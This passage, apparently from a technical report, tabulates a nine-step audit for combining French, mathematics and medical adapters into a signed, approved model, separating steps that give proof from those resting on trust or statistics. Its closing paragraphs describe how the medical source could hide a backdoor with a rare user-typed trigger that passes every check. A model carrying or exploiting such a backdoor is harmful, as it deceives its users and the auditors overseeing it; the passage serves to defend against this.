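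| Step | What a pass establishes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two sources send hashes of their data and settings, and the medical source sends a hash of its adapter, before anyone sees the others' material | No source changed its contribution afterwards | Proof |
| 2. The auditor draws new random numbers and trains the French and mathematics adapters | Their weights come from the declared data and settings | Proof |
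| 3. Reviewers examine both data sets together | The reviewers found no examples that teach unwanted behaviour | Trust in their judgement |
| 4. The auditor checks the medical adapter's declared base, norm and rank | The file is within the stated limits | Proof of the limits, trust in the declared base |
| 5. The medical source describes its training | Nothing that the auditor can check | Trust |
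| 6. The auditor adds the adapters at the chosen factors, hashes the result and fixes the list | The approval can apply only to this model | Proof |
| 7. The auditor draws 10,000 new prompts and finds no unwanted behaviour | With 95% confidence, it occurs on less than 0.03% of such prompts | Statistical evidence |
| 8. The auditor tests all 12,000 inputs to the booking form | The form never produces the behaviour | Proof, if answers are repeatable |
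| 9. The auditor signs the list, and the serving software checks it before loading the model | Users get the approved model | Proof, plus trust in the software and the signing key |

The proofs also assume that the hash function is sound and that the auditor's own computers work correctly. Steps 7 and 8 can detect only behaviour that the auditor recognises as unwanted in an answer. At 3.6 seconds per answer, step 7 takes 10 hours on one GPU and step 8 takes 12 hours.

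In the first two steps, the medical source has to commit to its adapter before the auditor draws the random numbers, so it can't know the exact weights of the other two adapters or calculate an update that completes them precisely. It could still rely on something that nearly any French adapter would do, or put a whole backdoor into its own file. If the trigger is a rare phrase typed by a user, the backdoor could pass every step. The operator then has to decide whether to trust the medical source, find another source that shares its data, or leave the adapter out.

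If the operator later raises the French adapter's factor from 0.5 to 0.6, the results of steps 1 to 5 remain valid, but the auditor has to repeat steps 6 to 9.
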